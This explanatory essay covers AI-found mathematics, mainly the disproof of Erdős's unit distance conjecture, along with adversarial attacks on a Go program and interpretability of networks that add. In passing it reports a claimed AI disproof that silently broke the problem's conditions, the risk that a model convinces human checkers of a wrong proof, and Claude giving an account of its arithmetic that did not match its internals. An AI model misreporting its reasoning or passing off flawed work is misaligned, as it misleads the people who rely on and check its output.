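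Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any one fixed attack takes little computing power, so they think training it on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect it fully. Finding the attacks takes much more computing power. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defender. They also suggest training a program against a varied population of opponents, which might discover strategies like the cyclic attack and remove the weakness during training.

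## The disproof of the unit distance conjecture

Mathematicians can check every step of a proof, whereas nobody can check every position that a Go program might misjudge. In May 2026, a group of mathematicians checked a proof from an unreleased OpenAI language model. It answered a question that Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of problems, had asked in 1946, and the answer was the opposite of what he had predicted. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model.

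### Erdős's grid

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In an example from Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. In general, a unit-spaced row gives n − 1 pairs, and a unit-spaced square grid gives about 2n for large n.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* explains why this works using Pythagoras's theorem. If the grid lines are a fifth of a unit apart, a point 5 steps along a line is exactly one unit away, and so is a point 3 steps across and 4 steps up, because 3² + 4² = 5². A point far from the edge then has 12 neighbours at distance 1 instead of 4. On a 16 by 16 grid, the number of pairs one unit apart rises from 480 to 976.

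In general the spacing is 1/√m for some whole number m, and the number of neighbours depends on how many ways there are to write m as a sum of two squares. The best choices of m are products of primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. Taking m = 5 × 13 gives 16 neighbours, and m = 5 × 13 × 17 gives 32. Each new prime doubles the number, but it also makes m larger, and the grid has to be wider than √m steps or most of the neighbours fall outside it. On the 16 by 16 grid, m = 65 already does worse than m = 25, with 912 pairs. Erdős found the best balance for large n and got about

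n^(1 + c / log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. Since log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better than his grid. For any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs should stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best proven upper bound, a constant times n^(4/3), is much higher and dates from 1984. Most experts agreed with Erdős. Nobody had improved on the grid, and Noga Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann had proved that a similar conjecture holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane.

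### A grid in many dimensions

The model's proof starts with a grid in many dimensions and projects it onto the plane. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the argument, followed by separate comments from its nine authors.

In the argument, the point (a, b) of the plane corresponds to the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Two points are one unit apart if their difference has absolute value 1. For example, (3 + 4i)/5 has absolute value 1, so in the grid of points whose coordinates are multiples of 1/5, adding it to any point gives another grid point one unit away. A grid that contains more numbers with absolute value 1 has more unit distances.

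Such numbers come from splitting primes into factors. In the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers, 5 is not prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). The two factors are complex conjugates, so they have the same absolute value, and dividing 2 + i by 2 − i gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1.

The Gaussian integers belong to one of the simplest *number fields*, which are systems made by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the ordinary fractions. The *degree* of a field is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its members. It is 2 here, since a and b are enough, but other fields have arbitrarily high degrees. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a single ordinary prime (Alon and colleagues use 101) can split into f mirror-image pairs of factors. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations, and allowing powers of the factors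 gives many more.

Not every combination corresponds to a number in the field. The combinations fall into a limited number of classes, and dividing one by another gives a number in the field only if both are in the same class. If there are far more combinations than classes, some class must contain many of them, and dividing these by one another gives the numbers of absolute value 1.

The integers of such a field form a grid in 2f dimensions, which can be pictured as f planes, with each integer having a position in every plane. The proof uses fields in which a number with absolute value 1 in one plane has absolute value 1 in all of them, so adding such a number moves a grid point by exactly one unit in each plane. The construction takes all the grid points within a fixed distance R of a centre in every plane, so that many points stay inside the set when they move by one unit. It then keeps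 only each point's position in one of the planes. These positions are all different, and any two points that differ by one of these numbers are exactly one unit apart.

Suppose that the set has n = A^f points and that the average point has B^f neighbours, where A and B are fixed and B is greater than 1. Then the number of neighbours is

B^f = n^(log B / log A),

which is a fixed power of n. If A were 1,000 and B were 2, each point would have about n^0.1 neighbours. A fixed power of this kind, however small, is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture.

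Keeping A and B fixed as the degree grows is hard because, in most sequences of fields, the grid becomes sparser and the classes more numerous too quickly. Golod and Shafarevich had found infinite towers of fields in which neither happens too quickly, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown that chosen primes can keep splitting at every level of such a tower. Other mathematicians had used these towers to build error-correcting codes and dense sphere packings, problems that already involve many dimensions. The disproof was new in letting the degree grow without limit in a problem about the plane.

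### The size of the gain

The model's proof showed only that some ε exists. The simplified version by Alon and colleagues gives an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, sharpened every step and raised ε to 0.014114, about a twenty-fourth of the largest value the 1984 upper bound allows. The remaining choice of parameters is suited to a computer search, and *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) treats it as a search problem.

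Even Sawin's figure is a gain only for enormous sets. The factor n^0.014114 does not reach 2 until n is about 2 × 10²¹, and at that size a point in Erdős's grid can have more than 16,000 neighbours. Understanding AI shows a small arrangement, built in a similar way to the model's, that has 5,916 unit distances among 1,345 points, while Erdős's grid has 7,632 among only 1,296 points.

### Why nobody had found it

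Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, gives the strongest modern statement of the wide-exploration explanation in his part of the paper by Alon and colleagues. To find the construction, he writes, a good mathematician would have had to

1. spend a lot of time on the problem in the first place;
2. try seriously to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős kept saying that it was true;
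3. believe that Erdős's grid was worth generalising to other number fields, and spend a lot of time on that too;
4. know enough class field theory, a specialised branch of number theory, to see that existing results supply the right fields.

Each of these four conditions was unlikely, and all had to hold together, but the model met them. Bloom adds that AI systems often surprise people most when they persist with an approach that a mathematician might have dismissed as a waste of time.

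Sawin explains why this approach looked unpromising. The natural way to generalise Erdős's argument is to choose another field and, as he did, keep it fixed while the radius grows. But for a large radius the primes of one field are about as useful as those of any other, and the calculation gives Erdős's bound again. The choice of field therefore seems not to matter, and there is no reason to try fields of ever higher degree. The bound improves only if one holds the radius fixed and lets the degree grow. Thompson's early experiments with the tone circuit had a similar problem, since their score did not increase for small steps in the right direction.

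Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist in Toronto, had come quite close to a disproof. He worked briefly on a counterexample from a varying family of number fields, but kept their degree bounded. He had thought of letting the degree increase, which he calls "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often doesn't work out. There are also many ways to choose the size of the primes, the radius and the amount of splitting in the construction, and intuition is little help in choosing among them.

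Tsimerman's account makes this abandoned region better documented than any in the earlier cases. A capable mathematician saw how to explore it but judged it a poor use of time and didn't continue. Most others overlooked the region because they were trying to prove the conjecture or had never worked on it.

Melanie Matchett Wood, a number theorist at Harvard, believes that the experts who studied the model's proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one a month earlier. Nobody can test this, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. But Wood also says that without the model's proof, nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group or join it.

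Later work gives her some support. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues soon used similar techniques on another of Erdős's open problems, the sum-product conjecture. Bloom had already thought about that problem a good deal, and he remarked that people try harder once they know something might be possible. But they also had a new method by then, so encouragement was not the only change.

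### Nine mathematicians, several explanations

The mathematicians agreed that the result was impressive but disagreed about what had produced it. Arul Shankar thought it showed that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new and had "just executed like an amazing mathematician". Bloom was a little less surprised once he learned that the construction was a natural, though far from trivial, extension of Erdős's own. Shankar called the proof very "human". Experts had not expected the answer, but the argument was not alien to them as the tone circuit was to engineers.

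Daniel Litt, who helped to check the proof, suggests that experts may have missed the result because of how people organise research. Those working on a problem may settle on a wrong belief about the answer, or the solution may need ideas from a field they do not know. In either case, specialisation would have kept mathematicians from finding some good results. Litt also notes that AI systems work through whole lists of problems, while a mathematician chooses a few and tries to understand them deeply. He told Scientific American that the model "got lucky" in finding a case where experts had missed something, but he suspects that such cases are not very rare.

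Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, offers a way to measure how hard the proof was to find. He imagines giving an expert a series of hints and asks how short the series could be if the expert is to reconstruct the proof. If the hints take k bits to write down and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t,

because an expert without hints could try all 2^k possible series. Ten bits of hints would mean 1,024 series to try, and 40 bits about a trillion.

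For the unit distance problem, Gowers's first hint is to look for a counterexample. In principle this gives only one bit of information, since the alternative is to look for a proof, but it gave more than that because hardly anyone would have expected a counterexample. Gowers had thought about the problem a little and had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. A further hint would be to generalise Erdős's grid. At Sawin's suggestion, he adds another, which is to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He guesses that this series of hints is fairly short, and that the series needed for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related Erdős problem would be quite a bit longer.

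There is some evidence that he is right. Understanding AI reports that soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, could also disprove the conjecture with a small hint.

In terms of Gowers's measure, a wide search here could mean trying many short series of hints. There are few enough of these to explore a good share of them, whereas there are far too many possible proofs. A system could cover much of the range of sensible strategies if it knew enough mathematics to carry each one out. People could do the same in principle, but each strategy may take them weeks.

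### How widely the model searched

Two of Bloom's four conditions concern attention and belief, one concerns *persistence*, which means continuing with an approach without signs of progress, and one concerns breadth of knowledge. None of them specifies how many candidates the solver must examine, so a system with plenty of persistence and knowledge could meet all four while exploring few ideas.

The public information about the run fits this description better than it fits exhaustive search. OpenAI (2026) says that the model was general-purpose, without special training in mathematics or additional software to search through proof strategies. The team asked it whether Erdős was right, and it produced hundreds of pages of reasoning. According to Alon and colleagues, it generated the proof "in one shot", and people then improved the exposition with help from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant.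 Hundreds of pages have room for perhaps a few hundred ideas, whereas AlphaEvolve could score millions of candidates in a single experiment.

"One shot" means the mathematics came from a single run, not that OpenAI made only one attempt. The company later measured how often its model solved the problem with different amounts of computing. Understanding AI reports that the model succeeded only about half the time, even with the most computing. At that rate, five runs would all fail only about 3% of the time, so a success with that much computing need not have been a fluke. A blind search of possible proofs would almost never succeed, so the model must have had a strong bias towards promising mathematics, presumably from training on what people had written.

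Shankar describes a different bias. In most of its recorded thoughts, the model was trying to build a counterexample rather than prove the conjecture. It went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. It suggested that the enormous degree of certain constructions might be "a source of possible counterexamples". Shankar infers some combination of good intuition, willingness to try ideas that were unlikely to work, and a predisposition to attempt constructions. That predisposition helped because the conjecture was false, but it would have wasted most of the run if the conjecture had been true.

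Scientific American reports that outside experts saw only OpenAI's edited version of the model's reasoning, so they can't tell how many dead ends the company left out.

### A second route to the same construction

A team at Google later tried the problem with a system that does search widely, described in *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026). The system runs many copies of a language model on one problem. Some copies propose strategies and others look for flaws in them. The system then merges random groups of proposals, together with the criticisms, until only one proposal is left. If no strategy is definite enough to build a proof on, the system explores again. It keeps a record of failed approaches so that later copies don't repeat them.

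Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system ran 15 rounds of exploration on the unit distance problem and wrote a 22-page draft with the same central idea as OpenAI's proof. Its largest searches on open problems started with slightly over 100 proposals. If every round was that large, it considered about 1,500 strategies, many more than a mathematician usually would but far fewer than a genetic algorithm.

Lin and colleagues call this an independent rediscovery, but they ran the experiment after the result was public. They disabled internet access, so the model could not look up the answer, but it could still have seen the answer in training, depending on when its training data ended. They also knew that the conjecture was false. If their instructions favoured looking for a better construction, the model started with the first of Gowers's hints.

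If the rediscovery was genuine, it suggests that a wide search can partly make up for a weaker model. The team found firmer evidence of this in a test on 300 theorems from published computer science research. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3% of them when asked directly and 54.0% with Colosseum, as judged by an automatic grader. So search can help a lot even when the model's knowledge stays the same.

But running more copies does not guarantee more varied ideas. Lin and colleagues note that if many proposals are versions of one idea, a rarer, different idea may be lost when the proposals are merged, before any copy has explored it properly. They suggest grouping the proposals by central idea and developing each group separately.

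### A wrong first move, and an instruction not to give up

Persistence does not explain every recent success. In the spring of 2026 Liam Price, an American amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of another Erdős problem, and the model solved it, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). The problem was about 60 years old and concerned *primitive sets*, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. For example, {4, 6, 9} is primitive, but {3, 6, 10} is not, because 3 divides 6.

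In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Terence Tao said that the people who had worked on this problem had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". He thought that the problem was perhaps easier than expected and that there had been some kind of mental block. If so, more patience would not have helped, because they would only have gone further in the wrong direction. The model's advantage was a different starting point, which requires neither a wide search nor a long one.

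Persistence seems more relevant to the cycle double cover conjecture, which several mathematicians had proposed independently about 50 years earlier. The conjecture is that a network of points joined by edges has a collection of closed loops that uses every edge exactly twice, as long as no single edge is the only connection between two parts of the network. For example, the outlines of a cube's six faces use every edge of the cube twice, because each edge borders two faces. The difficulty is to prove that such loops exist for every network that meets the condition, including those that cannot be drawn without edges crossing.

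The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* describes how 64 copies of the model, working in parallel, proved the cycle double cover conjecture in just under an hour. Carmesin's *The cycle double cover theorem* confirms that the proof is correct. OpenAI published the full instructions in *Prompt used for "A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture"*, which include resolving the conjecture "completely". Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* attributes the success to telling the model not to give up.

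If that is right, people had to ask the model to persist. To find out how much the request mattered, someone would have to compare many runs with and without it. Another possible cause of the success, more closely related to breadth of search, is the use of 64 parallel copies.

### Why counterexamples suit search

One reason to aim AI searches at disproofs, according to Sra (2026) in *GPT, the counterexample machine*, is that a single exception disproves a general claim, while a proof has to cover every case. The paper presents more than 15 counterexamples found with GPT Pro over 12 months. One concerns a proposed rule about the coefficients of certain polynomials. The model supplied a polynomial in five variables for which one coefficient is 7,125, while the rule allows at most 6,405. Anyone with a computer algebra program can confirm this.

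When Gowers first heard about the unit distance result, he misunderstood and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky, though he does not claim that this is what happened.

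The unit distance disproof is less like Sra's examples than this suggests. Erdős's conjecture is about what happens as n grows without limit, so no single arrangement of points can refute it. The model had to describe an infinite family of arrangements and prove something about all of them. It also could not easily have found them by improving a score. At any size a computer could handle, the new arrangements would probably have had fewer unit distances than the grid, as the one with 1,345 points did, and a search guided by that number would have discarded them. In this case, the model's ability to reason about sizes that nobody can test was more useful than testing many candidates.

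The cycle double cover result also shows that the successes are not limited to counterexamples. Gowers expected this, and in the same comment he bet that AI systems would soon solve many problems that are harder to dismiss as easier than they looked.

### The attempts nobody counted

Wood points out that the unit distance result does not show how often AI models have wrongly claimed a proof. OpenAI tried its model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but its announcement does not give the number of problems or failures. OpenAI measured a success rate of about a half on a problem it had singled out after the model solved it, so the rate for the whole collection could be far lower.

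Sra cites a website whose count of AI-assisted proofs and disproofs rose from 438 on 9 August 2026 to 506 on 25 August. Like the anecdotes about digital evolution, these figures don't include the number of attempts, so a success rate can't be calculated from them.

A few projects fix the number of problems in advance. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a set of research questions chosen to test AI systems, and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Sra describes the results from that set as more mixed. Lin and colleagues also used a fixed set, of 300 theorems, and their best method scored 71.0%, but people had already proved all of them. An unproved statement may be false or beyond any known method, so the success rate on open problems is likely to be lower.

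### The proof and the model that wrote it

The tone circuit failed outside one range of temperatures, and KataGo beat ordinary opponents but failed against others. A correct proof has no equivalent weakness, because it holds whenever its assumptions hold, and those assumptions are part of the theorem. The unit distance theorem covers infinitely many values of n, so readers can see that it may not apply to a particular n. Bloom has asked how common the suitable values are, which is a new question for mathematicians rather than a hidden fault in the proof.

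The idea behind the proof helped with the sum-product conjecture, but it may not work on more closely related problems. Sawin found serious obstacles in two of them: the smallest possible number of different distances among n points, and the unit distance problem in three-dimensional space. In the different-distances problem, each small prime helps much less, and obtaining enough suitable primes makes the grid too sparse.

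Each new problem can be a distribution shift for the model. One correct proof is evidence that it can reason well about number theory, but says little about how often its other arguments will contain mistakes. Wood expects that in many cases it will be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. A convincing but wrong proof would be a test exploit in which the test is a human reader's judgment. Readers were well protected this time because the argument was short and several specialists were willing to check it. Victor Wang, another of the nine commentators, thinks that a somewhat longer proof might have been harder to verify because fewer people would have taken the time to check it.

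Wood also found closely related ideas in the literature that the model's paper did not properly credit, and Bloom made a similar complaint about the cycle double cover proof. This doesn't affect the truth of either theorem, but it makes it harder to tell how much each model discovered and how much it recalled, and so how well it might do on a problem where the literature offers less help.

Some of the claimed disproofs may turn out to be invalid. Sra lists ten notable ones from 2026 and adds that another, of the Connes rigidity conjecture, is reportedly invalid. That conjecture concerns a restricted class of groups (algebraic structures that describe symmetry), and the AI system used a group outside that class without indicating this in its output.

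## The network that adds by trigonometry

Readers could check the unit distance proof, but nobody can trace how the model's weights produced it. Researchers can trace much more in a tiny network that has learned one simple task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a network that had learned a kind of addition and found that it added using sines and cosines.

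The task was addition modulo 113, in which the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. For example, 100 + 20 is 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. A person would add the numbers in the usual way and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more.

The network received each number as a separate symbol, with no digits and no indication that 5 comes after 4. The full addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800 sums, and kept the rest for testing. The network was a one-layer transformer, much smaller than the transformers in language models, but its roughly 226,000 weights were more than enough to memorise 3,800 answers.

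### Memorising first

At first the network did just that. It soon got every training sum right but still did poorly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums climbed to nearly 100%.

This delayed jump is known as *grokking*. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022). One of their networks learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It was almost perfect on that half within 1,000 steps, but needed close to a million to do as well on the other half. Anyone who had stopped the run at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise. The networks failed to generalise on some tables. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they never got beyond memorising within the allowed number of steps, even with 95% of the table to learn from.

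*Weight decay* often helps. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the data needed, compared with most other adjustments they tried. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar restraint. It isn't always essential, though, since the million-step run did not use it.

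### Addition as rotation

The trained network represents numbers as positions on a circle. Let w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k is the *frequency*. With k = 1, the numbers 0 to 112 go once round the circle in order. With k = 14, each number is 14 places further round than the one before. At each frequency, the network adds a and b as follows.

1. It converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
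2. It combines these to get the position of the sum, using the identities
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) and
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
3. It scores every possible answer c by
 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The network then adds the scores from several frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here only when c equals a + b modulo 113.

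A smaller modulus makes this easy to try by hand. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer should be 2, and let k = 1, so that w is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°. The number 5 is at 257.1°, with cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The number 4 is at 205.7°, with cosine −0.901 and sine −0.434. The identities give

cos(w(5 + 4)) = (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) ≈ −0.22 and
sin(w(5 + 4)) = (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) ≈ 0.97.

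These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, the position of the number 2. The table gives the score of each possible answer and shows what happens if the network also uses a second frequency, k = 2.

| Answer c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
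| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to find the answer, but adding the second increases the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong answer's from 0.38 to 1.60. The extra frequencies matter much more with 113 numbers on the circle. There, a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, so a little noise could erase the gap. The network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

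### Evidence from the weights

Nanda and colleagues found the method by applying a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the weights that represent the 113 symbols. A random set of weights would contain all 56 possible frequencies in similar amounts. These weights contained only six in substantial amounts, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five.

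The same five frequencies appeared in the network's output. For every pair of inputs the network produces 113 scores, about 1.4 million in all. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) accounted for 95% of the variation in these scores. Between input and output, 433 of the network's 512 neurons each followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

A good fit does not prove that the network relies on these waves, so the researchers tested this by removing frequencies from the output scores. Removing any one of the five made the error much larger, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the error fell by 70%, which means the rest of the output had been making the predictions slightly worse.

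They could then look back through the training run to find when the method appeared. They used two *progress measures*, quantities that track a mechanism as it forms inside a network. These were the error when the network could use only the five frequencies, and the error on the training sums when it could use everything except those five. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised answers. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it depended increasingly on the five frequencies, while its ordinary error on both the training sums and the unseen ones hardly changed. The jump in accuracy came after that, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

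The network that Nanda and colleagues studied progressed steadily towards the trigonometric method for thousands of passes before the change was noticeable in its accuracy. This conflicts with an earlier suggestion, which they cite, that a network wanders at random among weights that fit the training data until it comes across some that generalise. Such wandering would be a form of exploration, so the measurements bear directly on the wide-exploration explanation. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describes grokking as a competition that the generalising mechanism wins under weight decay because it is more efficient than memorising.

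### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59. They named the method described above the *clock* and found that some networks used a different method, which they called the *pizza*.

Both methods place the numbers on circles. The clock method adds the two angles, which requires multiplying sines and cosines together. The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which usually lies inside the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 4 and 5 lies towards half past four. The point halfway between 10 and 11 lies in exactly the opposite direction, and 10 + 11 is also 9 on a clock. All pairs that add up to 9 have their midpoints on this line through the centre. The network can therefore find the sum by identifying the line nearest the midpoint, as if the circle were a pizza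 cut into thin slices. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy for this kind of network to calculate, instead of multiplication.

The pizza's score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. If they are opposite each other, the factor is zero. The numbers 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre of the clock face, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums differ. With an odd modulus such as 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. A network reduced to one of its circles got only 32.8% of sums right. The complete network got them all, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

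The design of the network largely determines which method appears. *Attention*, the part of a transformer that decides how much each symbol contributes to the calculation, can be used to multiply. Zhong and colleagues added a setting that varied its strength from zero to normal. Networks with weak attention learned the pizza method, and those above a fairly sharp threshold learned the clock method. The threshold was higher for wider networks. Some networks seemed to run both methods side by side, and many used neither. Of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% arranged the numbers in clean circles by the researchers' strict measure. Others arranged them along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions.

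In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the clock and the pizza are separate methods. They downloaded trained networks of both kinds that Zhong and colleagues had released, then looked at whole groups of neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, they found the filled disc of midpoints that is supposed to mark a pizza. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

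*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) supports the opposite conclusion. It applies one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, which measures how little the scores depend on the distance between a and b, to networks trained on addition modulo 31. The original clock network scored 0.85 on this test and the pizza network 0.17. The new networks all scored between 0.976 and 0.990, regardless of which of several learning rules trained them. The two studies may not contradict each other, because this test uses the final scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined an early layer. A network could begin with midpoints and still remove the effect of distance by the end. Both studies describe the networks as working with waves, and they disagree only about the intermediate steps.

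*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also reports waves in an image-generating network that learned modular addition from pictures of numbers. Like the earlier network, it grokked and combined periodic patterns using trigonometric identities.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds the same method in a network that learned to multiply. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplication is therefore addition with the numbers reordered. An earlier study had found no clear pattern of frequencies in networks that multiply, but the pattern appears when the numbers are ordered by exponent.

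### Sums in language models

These networks learned only one table, whereas a language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three mid-sized models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

The models represent numbers along a kind of helix. As a number grows, its position moves steadily along a line and also goes around several circles, completing a turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, depending on the circle. These periods suit numbers written in base ten, since a period of 10 tracks the last digit and a period of 2 separates odd from even.

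To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with a different first number, then replaced the internal representation of that number with a helix for the original one. This raised the score of the original sum's answer 86% as much as copying in the original number's complete representation did. For a polynomial curve with the same number of adjustable terms, the figure was 37%. They also found that attention brings the helices for a and b together in the middle layers, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and the later layers convert it into an answer.

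Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. They suspect it uses the same trigonometric identities, and they say this may be one of several methods used at the same time, especially in Llama.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, described two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, differently. They found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to do arithmetic, and that most of these neurons followed simple rules. On the problem 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the answer is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Another may respond because 226 is even. No single rule gives the answer, but together they raise the score of 158 the most. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to such rules and called the result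 a "bag of heuristics".

They tested the idea by switching off all the neurons for one rule. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. When they switched off 25 neurons per layer chosen to match a particular problem, the model almost always got that problem wrong. In the intact model, problems it got wrong had more matching neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total, so its mistakes do not come from a shortage of rules.

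The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave of period 2, and one that responds to numbers ending in 8 repeats every 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that waves play a part but think they are only part of the mechanism, since a rule about answers between 150 and 180 is not periodic. The main disagreement is over whether the parts together form an algorithm. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) finds no consensus on this. It also raises the possibility that the mechanisms found so far are only incidental to how models add, because carrying is essential to adding long numbers and is difficult for models.

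### What Claude does and what it writes

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar result in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the sum, while another computes the last digit exactly. If the estimate is in the low nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95.

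When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, write 5 and carry the 1. Someone who had only this explanation would have thought Claude's method was ordinary, but nothing the researchers saw inside the model worked that way. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums internally without any such guide. The company also warns that its method of examining the model captures only a fraction of the computation, so a carrying step could have gone unnoticed.

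*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama-3.1-8B handles hours, days and months, suggests that general models don't use the small network's shortcut even when it would suit the problem. If Monday is 1, finding the day four days after Friday is the same problem as 5 + 4 modulo 7. A network trained only on addition modulo 7 would go straight to 2, or Tuesday. Llama first uses its ordinary base-ten addition to get 9 and then converts 9 into a day of the week, which is much closer to what a person would do. It adds the same way for all three kinds of problem, with the help of just 28 neurons.

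Language models also have a harder task than the small network, because ordinary numbers can be of any length. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that all the leading models it tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, added less reliably as the numbers got longer. Most errors came from misaligning the digits or mishandling a carry in a borderline case, where two digits add up to 9 or 10. These two kinds made up 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and 87.9% of Claude's. If the model has a fixed chance p of getting each borderline carry wrong, it gets n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, it would get a single borderline carry right 99% of the time, but all 50 in a long sum only about 60% of the time.

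### One path to a method nobody teaches

Gradient descent trained the small network in 40,000 steps from a single random set of weights, which is a very narrow search. Thompson's genetic algorithm had 50 circuits to compare at a time. The network still learned an unusual method, adding by trigonometry, so wide exploration isn't needed to produce one.

A defender of the explanation could argue that one network contains many partial solutions. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network ends up with, and Zhong and colleagues compare the frequencies to lottery tickets. In that sense, training does explore different possibilities in parallel across hundreds of neurons. But there are only 56 frequencies, and all of them lead to the same trigonometric method. Competition between neurons helps explain why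 one network uses frequencies 14 and 35 and another does not, but not why they use trigonometry, which has more to do with the biases of networks and their training.

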